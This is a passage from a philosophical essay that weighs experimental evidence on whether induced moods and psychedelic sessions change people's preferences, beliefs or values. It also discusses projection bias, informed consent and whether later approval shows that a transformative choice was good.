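In the imaginary case, the guest's pill moves speaking from last place to first by assumption. To find out what real moods do, psychologists and economists put people in a good or bad mood with something unrelated to the choices ahead, such as music or a film clip, and then offer them money on various terms. If people then choose differently, the mood may have changed their fundamental preferences or their beliefs, or it may only have swayed choices between options they valued almost equally.

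A person who wants to protect her preferences has little to fear from a mood that only changes her choices between options she ordinarily ranks almost equally, because she loses almost nothing by that ranking.

### Quiz scores and flights of stairs

In *Mood fluctuations shift cost–benefit tradeoffs in economic decisions* (2023), Heerema, Carrillo and colleagues tested 102 people in Paris twice, about two weeks apart. In each of 256 rounds, participants answered a general-knowledge question, saw a smiling or frowning face as feedback, chose between two offers, and rated their mood. During good spells, the researchers made the questions easier and showed a smile after half of the wrong answers, so participants saw a smile 76 percent of the time. During bad spells they saw one only 22 percent of the time. Their moods rose and fell accordingly, and nobody reported noticing the manipulation.

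Participants chose between a small unconditional sum and €30 with one of four drawbacks: a risk of losing €10 instead, a wait of up to a year, up to twelve flights of stairs to climb, or pages of text to copy in an invented language. They chose the €30 offer 5.1 percentage points more often in good spells than in bad ones. The difference ranged from 3.4 to 7.3 points across the four drawbacks, and not every difference was statistically significant on its own. The overall effect was about as large on the second visit as on the first.

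Heerema and colleagues then asked what kind of change would best explain these choices. In their model, the probability of taking the costly offer is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − cD)),

where D is the value of the costly offer minus the value of the free one, c measures how closely a person's choices follow D, and b is her general readiness to accept a cost. The model fitted best when mood changed b. A good mood therefore worked like a bonus added to any costly offer, whatever the prize or the price. A rival model, in which mood made money matter more, fitted much worse.

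This doesn't rule out Stigler and Becker's idea that tastes stay the same while prices change. If a good mood makes climbing stairs less tiring, it lowers the price of earning the €30. Such a model would need a separate mood parameter for each of the four costs, and Heerema and colleagues set it aside as too complex to compete with other models. They acknowledged they can't tell whether a good mood makes rewards look bigger or costs look smaller.

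### Close choices and firm ones

Before each choice, a computer used the participant's recent answers to pick two offers she would find almost equally attractive. This made small effects easier to detect. But it also means the 5-point effect comes from choices in which people had no strong preference, so the experiment doesn't show anyone reversing a firm one.

Under the formula, the same bonus would matter much less to someone who almost always or almost never takes the costly offer. Suppose a good mood adds 0.2 to b. Someone who would take the offer half the time now takes it 55 percent of the time, but a 95 percent chance of taking it rises only to 96 percent, and a 5 percent chance only to 6 percent.

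The guest ordinarily rates listening at 6 and speaking at 0, a firm preference. If elation added 1 to speaking because speaking is the risky option, she would still listen. If she had rated speaking at 5.5, the same bonus would lead her to speak, and by her ordinary standard she would lose only 0.5. Such a mood does little harm to her existing preferences, but it is also a poor way to revise them. A host who plays cheerful music won't make her really wish to speak. There may also be no second ranking for Pettigrew's method to average, only her usual ranking with a small bonus for speaking.

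A mood with a much stronger effect could reverse firm preferences. Heerema and colleagues suggest that mania and depression may be extreme versions of the same bias, since manic patients embark on risky projects and depressed patients avoid even actions with few drawbacks. If so, the depressed Charlie may be avoiding his cure partly because he is reluctant to do anything, and not only because of his considered view that life is pointless. But this comparison is only a suggestion, because depression lasts for months and the moods in this experiment lasted for minutes.

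There are also reasons to be cautious about the 5 points themselves. The choices were hypothetical, so participants didn't have to climb any stairs. In a pilot study with 21 people, the researchers carried out some of the choices and found an effect of similar size, but an earlier pilot with 25 people found no significant effect. Besides cheering people up, repeatedly getting quiz answers right may make them feel capable or lucky, and so expect to manage the stairs or win the gamble. Participants whose moods changed more also changed their choices more, while the amount of positive feedback they got made no clear difference. This suggests that something about how they felt was responsible, but confidence might well rise and fall with mood.

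### Odds, prizes and expectations

Music is closer to what people use before a party. Schulreich, Heussen and colleagues (2014), in *Music-evoked incidental happiness modulates probability weighting during risky lottery choices*, had 41 people come in four times, a week apart. At each visit, participants heard six minutes of happy music, sad music or random tones, or no music, and then made 50 choices between two lotteries, one usually riskier than the other. They then repeated the sequence. At the end, each participant received the winnings from one of their choices in cash.

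| Before the choices | Chose the riskier lottery, on average | Estimate for just after the music |
|---|---|---|
| Happy music | 47.4% | 50.5% |
| No music | 46.5% | 49.1% |
| Random tones | 44.2% | 43.1% |
| Sad music | 43.7% | 40.3% |

Happy music led to significantly more risk-taking than sad music did, but not more than silence. Most of the difference seems to come from the sad music and the tones making people cautious. By the end of each ten-minute block of choices, the differences had disappeared.

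The participants could see the odds, so the music can't simply have misinformed them about their chances. Schulreich and colleagues explained the results by how much weight people give to a probability they know. In their model, a chance p of winning the larger prize gets the weight

w(p) = exp(−β(−ln p)^α),

where α controls the shape of the curve and a higher β lowers it. Their estimates put α at about 0.55 throughout and β at 1.30 after happy music and 1.38 after sad music. A fifty-fifty chance then gets a weight of about 0.35 after happy music and 0.32 after sad music. In money, the average participant would give up €1.24 of a lottery's expected value to avoid the risk after happy music, and €1.34 after sad music.

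The mood would then act like one of the possible changes in the dinner guest, who may think a blunder as likely as ever but give it less weight. But Schulreich and colleagues acknowledged that their data fit another explanation equally well. With lotteries like these, giving more weight to the chance of the larger prize leads to the same choices as caring more about the additional money. So we can't tell from the experiment whether the music changed how people treated the odds or how much they valued the prizes.

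The evidence that moods change beliefs is better when people don't know the odds. Schulreich and colleagues cite earlier studies in which happy people judged unknown probabilities more optimistically and sad people judged them more pessimistically. In *Do incidental positive emotions induce more optimistic expectations of decision outcomes?*, Zhao and Zhou (2024) looked for signs of higher expectations in brain responses. They showed 83 students pleasant, unpleasant or neutral pictures, then let them either pass or turn over cards that won or lost 50 points. Students who had seen pleasant pictures took more risks than those who had seen unpleasant ones. When the result appeared, they also had a stronger brain response than the neutral group, of a kind that researchers associate with unexpected outcomes. Zhao and Zhou concluded that these students had expected to do better. This conclusion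 would be more convincing if the students had also reported higher expectations, because a brain response is an indirect measure of what someone expects.

If a good mood makes the guest overestimate her chances of being amusing, it has changed her beliefs rather than her fundamental preferences, so even a Humean can object.

### Failed replications

Not every experiment finds that mood affects choices. Efimov, Ntoumanis and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Induced Moods, Sensation Seeking, and Emotional Contagion on Economic Decisions*, showed 88 people in Moscow joyful, sad and neutral film clips. After each set, participants made 48 choices between keeping part of a sum of money and gambling for all of it. The clips changed their moods as intended, but mood had no significant effect on how often they gambled (p = 0.193). The wording of the offer had a clear effect, with participants gambling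 more when the safe option was described by how much they would lose than by how much they would keep.

The effect of mood came close to significance (p = 0.06) in the 32 of 48 choices where the safe and risky options had the same expected value. Where the safe option was better, people chose it 91 percent of the time and mood made no detectable difference (p = 0.72). We would expect this if moods only affect close choices. But only eight choices in each set favoured the safe option, so Efimov and colleagues could easily have missed a small effect.

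*Emotions and financial risk-taking in the lab* (Marini, 2023) combined 114 results from 26 articles. On average, happiness, sadness and anger had no effect on financial risk-taking, while fear made people slightly more cautious. If that is right, the guest's pill might affect her choices more by removing her dread than by making her happy.

Even the effect of fear on choices is uncertain. Masters, Lloyd and Starmer (2024), in *Do emotional carryover effects carry over?*, showed people a frightening scene from *The Shining*, news reports about the disease BSE in British cattle, or a documentary about the Great Barrier Reef. They then asked how much a chance of winning £12 was worth to them. The frightening scene and the news reports changed these valuations, but only among men, whereas Schulreich and colleagues had found no difference between men and women. The scene from *The Shining* did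 frighten people, but those who reported more fear did not value the lotteries differently, so the films may have affected choices through something other than the emotion the researchers meant to produce.

Other experiments have tested for changes in something closer to a person's values. In one from 2012, people who read a story meant to inspire awe, about climbing the Eiffel Tower and looking out over Paris, showed a stronger preference for experiences over material goods. In another, from 2015, people who recalled a moment of awe made more ethical decisions. Graziosi, Chirico and colleagues (2026) repeated both with about two and a half times as many participants, among the six studies in *A series of replication attempts of experimental awe-induction effects*, and generally couldn't reproduce the earlier findings. A lack of awe doesn't explain the result in one of the six, where a video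 of mountains raised people's awe to 7.7 on an 11-point scale, compared with 4.3 after a dull interview.

These failures make it harder to believe that a few minutes of wonder will make people less selfish, or that a brief feeling, on its own, gives people better values. They don't refute Murdoch's claim about unselfing, because the mother-in-law in her example looked again patiently and over time, and because a video is much weaker than a psychedelic drug.

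### Waiting for money

In the Paris experiment, people in good moods were more willing to wait for money. Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Carpe Diem?*, found the opposite. In one of their two studies, 62 Chinese students watched cheerful or neutral videos and then chose between 200 yuan later and a smaller amount sooner. The cheerful group was less patient when the smaller amount was available that day, but the two groups made similar choices when it was 15 days away.

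The cheerful students also judged the same delays to be longer. This could make someone look less patient even if her attitude to waiting hadn't changed. At a discount rate of 0.2 a day, the guest's rested morning, worth 6 at once, is worth 5 the night before. If elation makes one night feel as long as two days, the morning is worth only 6/1.2² ≈ 4.2, although the rate is still 0.2. This explanation is consistent with stable preferences, since only the guest's sense of time has changed. But it can't fully explain the results, because if every delay felt longer, the cheerful students should also have been less patient when both payments were in the future.

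The rest of the evidence on patience is just as mixed. Calluso, Devetag and Donato (2021), in *I Feel Therefore I Decide*, found that anger, fear, sadness and disgust all made people prefer immediate rewards to later ones and risky rewards to certain ones. Only the first finding agrees with the Paris results. *Gender differences in the effects of emotion induction on intertemporal decision-making* reviews earlier work and concludes that good and bad moods can each make people more or less patient, possibly because researchers induce the moods in different ways.

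If Zhou and colleagues are right, a good mood affects choices about tonight but not choices between next month and the month after. That would fit the suggestion that a few drinks change what people want from the evening but not what they want from next week. It would also mean that the guest's mood is less likely to distort her longer-term plans, though an experiment about 200 yuan is weak evidence that she would judge a job offer well at nine o'clock.

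### A bias or an estimate

It seems plainly irrational to climb more stairs for €30 because you have just answered a geography question, which has nothing to do with the stairs. A decision-maker who considered only the two offers would ignore the question, so on this reading the mood effect is a bias.

Heerema and colleagues also describe a more favourable reading, which they trace to Eldar and colleagues. On this reading, a forager's mood works as a running estimate of how rewarding her surroundings are. Good things in nature tend to come together. When the first fruit ripens in spring, more will follow over the next few weeks, and small animals will leave their burrows. If finding fruit lifts the forager's mood, and a better mood makes her search further, she will put in more effort when there is more to find.

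Conversation may be like this too. Suppose half of all dinners are friendly, and a remark succeeds 80 percent of the time at a friendly dinner and 30 percent at an unfriendly one. Before anyone has spoken, a remark has a 55 percent chance of success. If the guest's first remark succeeds, the probability that the dinner is friendly rises from 0.5 to 0.4/0.55 ≈ 0.73, and the chance that her next remark will succeed rises to about 66 percent. If that success improves her mood and the better mood makes her speak again, the mood has led her to do what the evidence supports.

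Her pill would put her in the same mood without the laughter, but her next remark would still have a 55 percent chance of success. The more accurately a person's moods reflect her surroundings, the more she loses by setting her mood with a chemical. This supports the view that she should protect her ordinary ranking only if her usual mood is a good guide. It isn't if she dreads every dinner because of one silence long ago.

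The two readings are compatible. Heerema and colleagues think that the mechanism evolved because it was useful, and that it still operates automatically where it isn't useful, as in their laboratory. Their experiment tested only whether mood affects choice. It didn't test whether mood accurately reflects costs and rewards, because the researchers made the quiz unrelated to the offers.

It is also unclear whether bad moods make people impatient. *Adapting temporal preference to scarcity* reports that people who had felt more fear, sadness and anger over the past day were less willing to wait for money. Taking what is available may be sensible when times are hard. But the study measured moods people already had, so it can't show that the moods caused their impatience.

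People can also correct for a mood. Heerema and colleagues say it may be enough to realize that the mood could be influencing the decision. The guest can do this more easily than a shopper who doesn't notice the music, because she knows what she swallowed and when.

### Predicting one state from another

To decide at seven o'clock whether to take the pill, the guest has to predict how the evening will seem to her at nine. Loewenstein argued that calm people underestimate how much hunger, craving or pain will affect them. People in Read and van Leeuwen's snack study made a related mistake by letting their appetite at the time sway their choices.

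Economists call this tendency projection bias. In a simple model that Loewenstein helped to develop, a person's forecast lies somewhere between the truth about her future state and how things seem to her now:

forecast = (1 − k) × utility in the future state + k × utility in the present state.

If k is 0, she predicts perfectly. If k is 1, she assumes that she will always feel as she does now.

The guest rated speaking while elated at 8, listening while calm at 6 and speaking while calm at 0, on the single scale that treats elation as a circumstance. If k is 0.5, she expects speaking while elated to be worth 4, which is less than the 6 for listening, so she refuses the pill even though it would have given her a better evening. She will take it only if k is below 0.25.

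At nine o'clock she makes the opposite mistake. If the host asks her to give a speech next month, when she will be sober, she expects it to be worth 4 when it will be worth 0. She might agree in return for a favour worth only 3, and regret it.

Every view that requires her to foresee the altered state has this problem, including Pettigrew's and the one that treats elation as a circumstance. Her dozen dinners on the pill may reduce it. The evidence also comes mainly from studies of hunger and other bodily states, and neither Heerema's team nor Schulreich's asked people to predict how a mood would change their choices.

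Projection bias also makes it harder to tell whether a mood has changed someone's preferences. If the guest ranks her options differently at seven and at nine, she may only have made a bad forecast at one of those times. She could find out by writing down her predictions before each dinner and comparing them with what she reports during it. If the gap narrows with experience, at least part of the disagreement came from mispredicting her own future. If she learns to predict her elated wishes perfectly but still thinks them foolish at seven, better forecasting won't settle the disagreement.

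## What lasts after the state ends, and what later approval proves

In the music experiment, the effect on people's choices disappeared within ten minutes. Psychedelic drugs are much stronger. Psilocybin, the active compound in magic mushrooms, works for several hours, and many people who have taken it say their values were still different months later. If they are right, a temporary state can make a lasting change to a person's ordinary ranking of preferences, as well as replacing it for an evening. The guest would then have more at stake than four hours of talking. She would also have a reason to distrust her approval the next morning, because the pill might have changed the standards she judges by.

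### Values three months after one dose

Kerr-Gaffney, Myrtle and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of psilocybin on personality, psychiatric symptoms, and values*, analysed a trial at King's College London in which 89 healthy volunteers took randomly assigned capsules containing 10 mg of psilocybin, 25 mg of psilocybin, or only starch. On days 8 and 85, the volunteers filled in the Life Changes Inventory, a questionnaire designed for people who have had near-death experiences. People rate how much each of its 50 items about values and attitudes has changed since the experience, from −2 (strongly decreased) to +2 (strongly increased). These are the estimated average changes on day 85.

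| Values | Placebo | 10 mg | 25 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 items | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Appreciation of life | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Self-acceptance | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Concern for others | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Concern with worldly achievement | 0.01 | −0.24 | −0.09 |

Both psilocybin groups differed significantly from the placebo group on the first four rows, but only the 10 mg group did on the last row. The changes are modest, since 0.5 is halfway between no change and the smallest increase a person could report on an item. They also lasted, as the averages for all 50 items had been almost the same on day 8, at 0.48 and 0.42.

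However, nobody measured these values before the volunteers took the capsules, so the volunteers had to compare their present values with their memory of the old ones. Most of them must also have known whether they had taken psilocybin, because its effects are hard to miss. Someone who knows she has taken a psychedelic, and has heard that psychedelics change people, is likely to look for changes in herself. More than a third of the volunteers had taken psilocybin before and may have had firm ideas about what it does.

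The trial did include two questionnaires, on empathy and social responsibility, that volunteers answered before and after the dose. The groups did not differ significantly on either. Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues acknowledge that these questionnaires overlap with parts of the Life Changes Inventory that did show a change. A standard personality test given before and after also showed no differences between the groups. So the volunteers who took psilocybin believed they cared more about other people, but their answers to questions about how they treat and feel about others didn't clearly change.

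Volunteers who felt more bliss and unity during the session reported more change in their values afterwards. The experience may have changed their values, or people who describe a session enthusiastically may simply describe its results enthusiastically too.

Researchers sometimes encourage such expectations. *Long-lasting subjective effects of LSD in normal subjects* reports that staff in a well-known psilocybin study told volunteers beforehand that the session could increase their awareness and insight. All 30 volunteers already took part in religious or spiritual activities, so they may have been unusually ready to find meaning in the session. Little other research exists to check the results against. The review *The psychedelic afterglow phenomenon* lists 12 measures of particular traits, values and attitudes after a session, and researchers had used only one, optimism, more than once.

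### What other people noticed

In *A Transformative Trip?* (2024), Neitzke-Spruill, Beit and colleagues interviewed 26 people who had taken psilocybin or ayahuasca (a psychedelic brew from the Amazon) at retreats. Twenty described insights they thought they couldn't have had without the drug, and all but one reported some lasting change. Nineteen said their behaviour had changed, 18 their desires, 13 their values, 12 their identity and 10 their beliefs.

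Even among the 13 who mentioned values, some had only become clearer about the values they already held and better at living by them. Likewise, someone who drinks less after a retreat may have lost a fundamental preference for drinking, or may have always wanted to stop and finally managed it.

The interviews show how people understand these changes, but not how common they are. Nine participants were personal contacts of the researchers and their networks, and the other 17 answered flyers that retreat organizations had passed on. Half of the 26 had been to more than one retreat, and people who regret their first retreat are less likely to book a second or volunteer to talk about it. There was also no comparison group. Most participants had gone on retreat to work on themselves, so some might have changed their diet or left a bad relationship that year even without a retreat.

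Weiss, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Examining changes in personality following shamanic ceremonial use of ayahuasca*, had two advantages over the interviewers: they measured personality before the ceremonies, and they also asked people close to the participants. The 256 participants at three centres in South and Central America rated themselves, and friends or relatives rated 110 of them. The table shows how much the average ratings had changed three months later, on a five-point scale. Neuroticism here means being prone to worry and low moods.

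| Trait | Participants' own ratings | Friends' and relatives' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | −0.46 | −0.35 |
| Openness | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Extraversion | +0.20 | No significant change |
| Conscientiousness | +0.17 | No significant change |
| Agreeableness | +0.11 | No significant change |

The friends and relatives agreed that the participants had become calmer, but didn't clearly see them becoming more sociable, organized or kind. With only 110 ratings, small changes could have gone undetected. *Scientists examine whether ayahuasca ceremonies are linked to changes in narcissistic traits* (Hedrih, 2023) describes a related study in which participants reported small decreases in their own narcissism that their peers didn't confirm.

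Expectation explains part of the drop in neuroticism. Participants who expected to become calmer improved by 0.37 more than the others. But the 106 who didn't expect this also improved, as did people who were not very suggestible. Conscientiousness did not increase significantly after three months among people who hadn't expected it to.

Weiss and colleagues had no control group, though. People may book a retreat when they are feeling especially bad, and many would feel better three months later wherever they went. The friends and relatives weren't fully independent judges either. Participants supplied their names, according to the supplementary material, and people close to the participants probably knew about the trip and hoped it would help.

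The best-supported lasting change is therefore reduced worry. This needn't involve any change in fundamental preferences, just as the guest could talk more without her dread and still want company no more than before.

### Agreeing to an unknown change

Doctors are testing psychedelics as treatments for depression and addiction, so it matters whether a patient can agree in advance to a session that may change her values. Medical ethics requires informed consent, which means the patient must understand whatever is important to her decision.

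Jacobs (2023), in *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy*, argued that patients can't fully meet this requirement. He applied L. A. Paul's argument about transformative experiences to psychedelic sessions, and distinguished two purposes of informed consent. The first is to give the doctor permission, so that the treatment doesn't violate the patient's rights, and the second is to help the patient choose what suits her own values. Consent fails to serve the second purpose if a woman who badly wants children accepts a treatment without realizing it may make her sterile.

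Smith and Sisti (2020), in *Ethics and Ego Dissolution*, had proposed a more thorough consent process for psilocybin, which would warn patients that their personality and outlook might change. Jacobs thought this might be enough for a patient to give permission. But he didn't think it could help her work out whether the treatment suits her values, and he called her decision a leap of faith, since she can't know what the session will be like or what she will value afterwards.

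One reply is that patients often know enough to judge whether a treatment serves their present values, even if they can't imagine the session. A man who has been depressed for ten years can make that judgment if he knows he wants to stop being depressed and has good evidence that the treatment often works. This seems right for someone who wants to escape his condition, but it doesn't help with Charlie, who thinks his depression shows him the truth. Neitzke-Spruill and colleagues mention another reply, by Kious, Peterson and McGuire, who doubt that psychedelic sessions are more transformative than other common medical experiences and think patients could give valid consent even if they were.

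Most of the retreat participants said they had been able to make an informed decision, but they said this after the retreat. If a session changes what people care about, it may also change how much they think they needed to know beforehand.

In *Transient or transformative?* (2026), the philosopher Chiara Caporuscio argues that in most cases the session only begins a transformation, which the patient has to carry out when sober. *The trip is not the transformation* describes a patient who had been drinking since he was seventeen and found alcohol "irrelevant" after one session. Caporuscio would call this an epiphany rather than a transformation. To change his life, he still has to turn down drinks, and perhaps find friends who don't drink. She compares this to falling in love, which takes a first conversation, a dinner and a decision to call again. Because the patient makes his choices with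 a clear head, she thinks he is continuous enough with the man who signed the consent form for his consent to mean something.

Some of the evidence fits Caporuscio's account. A few of the retreat participants went back to their old lives and found that the changes they had intended didn't last. But the London volunteers reported as much change in their values after a week as after twelve. If later choices produced most of the change, we would expect it to grow over that time. Caporuscio could answer that people may feel their values have changed long before they live differently, and that the volunteers' reports are unreliable anyway. She also mentions a study in which friends and family did not confirm participants' glowing reports about ayahuasca. That description fits the results on narcissism but not those on neuroticism, which friends and family did confirm.

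A clear head may also not be enough, because when the patient decides on Tuesday not to drink, he may be relying on values he acquired in Monday's session. If the session only gave him a vivid idea of life without alcohol, he can judge that life by his old values and reject it. If it changed his core preferences, he could still go back to his old life but would not want to. So Caporuscio's argument about consent depends on the session leaving most of a patient's values as they were. The evidence so far is consistent with this but too weak to establish it.

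### "I'll be glad I did it"

People who take psychedelics usually approve of having done so. In a small study of immigrants and refugees, *Long-term benefits to psychological health and well-being after ceremonial use of Ayahuasca*, all the participants described the change in their well-being as positive and desirable after two to four weeks, and 93 percent still did after three to four months. In *Characterization and prediction of acute and sustained response to psychedelic psilocybin*, which tested psilocybin at a mindfulness retreat, 85 percent of those who took it later ranked the experience among the ten most meaningful of their lives. Most of the placebo group said theirs was about as meaningful as something that happens once a month, once a year or once every five years.

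Jacobs said that a zero regret rate among vampires wouldn't be very reassuring to someone deciding whether to become one. Someone who becomes a vampire acquires a vampire's tastes and judges the decision by them.

Elizabeth Harman examined this problem in 2009, and *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) explains her argument with two examples. In the first, you would rather stay on the sofa with a book on a cold night, but you go for a run because you know you will be glad you did. This seems sensible. In the second, Deborah is deciding when to become pregnant. Because she has a virus, a child she conceives now will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty, and waiting three months would avoid that risk. If she doesn't wait, she will love the child she has and won't wish she'd had a different one, so she will be glad of her decision. But that is a bad reason to conceive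 now.

The two cases differ in what would make each person glad. The runner will be glad because she feels healthier, which she already wanted when she was on the sofa. If the run went badly, she would probably regret it. Deborah's approval comes from her attachment to her child, which she would form whether or not her decision was a good one.

Approval is evidence that a choice was good only if a person is more likely to approve of good choices than of bad ones. Suppose someone considering a pill with permanent effects thinks there is an even chance it would be good for her. If she would approve of it afterwards 95 percent of the time whether it was good or bad, her approval leaves the chance at 50 percent. If she would approve 90 percent of the time when it was good and 30 percent when it was bad, her approval raises the chance to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15) = 75 percent.

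Gandhi would approve of the murder pill after taking it, and Charlie would approve of the cure. So if we think only the cure would be an improvement, later approval can't be our reason.

### As judged by themselves

The same problem arises when someone else influences the choice. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use "nudge" for a way of presenting options that steers people without removing any, such as listing a cafeteria's healthy dishes first. They proposed that a nudge is acceptable if it makes people better off "as judged by themselves". On Pettigrew's reading, this means the judgment a person would make afterwards, with plenty of time to think, all the relevant evidence and no errors in her reasoning. We should ask whether she is glad that someone nudged her as well as whether she is glad of what she chose. A guest whose host had slipped the drug into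 her drink might be happy that she talked and still object to what he did.

L. A. Paul and Sunstein later pointed out that the test seems to go wrong when a nudge changes people's values. Suppose the government nudges a man who prefers not to have children into adopting a child. He comes to love the child and is glad of the nudge, so the nudge passes the test. But he is glad only because the nudge changed what he wants.

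An obvious remedy is to require the person's approval both before and after the change. This rules out nudging the man who doesn't want a child, as well as Deborah's pregnancy and Gandhi's pill. But Pettigrew describes another prospective parent for whom this requirement isn't enough. He gives the two cases these utilities.

| Case | When | Life without a child | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|---|
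| Happy parent | Before adopting | 12 | 8 |
| Happy parent | After adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent | Before adopting | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent | After adopting | 8 | 12 |

The unhappy parent prefers having a child both before and after adopting, so he approves of the choice each time. Yet adopting lowers the value he places on his life from 120 to 12. If he didn't adopt, he would slightly regret it but still value his life at 120.

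Pettigrew keeps both questions but asks them about the weighted average of a person's values at different times, rather than his values at one time. Suppose each man gives his present values three times the weight of his future values. For the unhappy parent, adopting is worth 3/4 × 128 + 1/4 × 12 = 99, which is less than 120, so the nudge fails. For the happy parent, adopting is worth 3/4 × 8 + 1/4 × 128 = 38, which is more than 12. He would still favour adopting afterwards, when he gives more weight to his values as a parent, so the nudge passes.

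The second result is surprising, because nudging this man into parenthood was the example that made the original test look wrong. With these numbers, Pettigrew's test forbids the nudge only if the man gives his present self more than 29 times the weight of his future self. Pettigrew may be right that the man's future happiness is worth a change of values. But someone who objected to the government changing a man's values at all will not accept an average in which the new values can outweigh the old ones.

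Pettigrew also admits that a government may not know what weights people use, and that many people have never settled on any. The guest still has to decide on weights, but only her own.

On this theory, the later self's preferences are part of what makes the choice good, so they count even if the choice produced them. Later approval is therefore not evidence of some separate fact about whether the choice was good. The exception is values that the person finds morally abhorrent. Gandhi can therefore disregard the preferences of the killer he would become, but he has to make that moral judgement before he takes the pill, because afterwards he would judge differently.

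### When the ordinary ranking returns

Unlike a new parent, the guest can judge her experience by the standards she had before it. By the next morning she again prefers listening, as she did at seven o'clock, and she now knows how the evening went.

This should make her approval more informative. At nine o'clock, she might approve 95 percent of the time whether or not the evening was good by her ordinary standards, so her approval then tells her almost nothing about that. In the morning, she might approve of 80 percent of the good evenings and 20 percent of the bad ones. If she started with an even chance, her approval in the morning raises the chance that the evening was good to 80 percent. (These percentages are invented, but the order is plausible for a drug that makes people pleased with themselves.)

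Her approval could still mislead her. If the pill has lasting effects, as psychedelics may, her ordinary ranking may not have fully returned. She could check by writing down at seven what would make the evening a success and reading it the next day. The London volunteers couldn't do this for most of their values, because nobody had asked about them before the dose.

She may also have formed an attachment, as Deborah would. Suppose she told the story of her friend's divorce, and the man beside her found it so funny that they became close. A year later she wouldn't undo the evening, because she would lose him. But she can be glad she met him and still think telling the story was wrong. She can separate the two judgments by asking whether she would want to tell it again at a dinner where she wouldn't meet anyone new.

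Her ordinary ranking isn't neutral either. If she is usually afraid of what people think of her, that fear will still influence her judgement after the drug has stopped doing so, and she may wake up ashamed of a perfectly friendly conversation. Her disapproval would then be as predictable as her approval was at nine, and she could learn just as little from it.

Greg Egan's "Axiomatic" shows another way that approval can outlast a temporary state. In the story, a pacifist buys an implant so that he can kill the robber who shot his girlfriend. According to Nebu, a reader of erratio's post, the implant almost prevents the killing. When the pacifist faces the robber, nothing matters to him any more, not even his girlfriend's death, so he turns to leave. He shoots only when the robber rushes at him, and feels no remorse.

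Suppose the pacifist, who ends the story intending to get a permanent implant, still wants one after the first has stopped working. This might not show that the implant improves him, even though a defender could say that he has tried both outlooks and that his ordinary self prefers the new one. His ordinary self is grieving, and has now also killed a man. The implant would make him believe that people don't matter, and so that he has lost nothing and done nothing wrong. He could want it because it would stop his grief and guilt, without thinking that its view of people is true or that it would make him better.

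The guest may have a milder version of this motive. If she wakes up embarrassed by what she said, she may look forward to next Friday's pill because it will stop the embarrassment. She would then want to repeat the evening because of her ordinary preferences, but that wouldn't show that the first evening had been a good idea.
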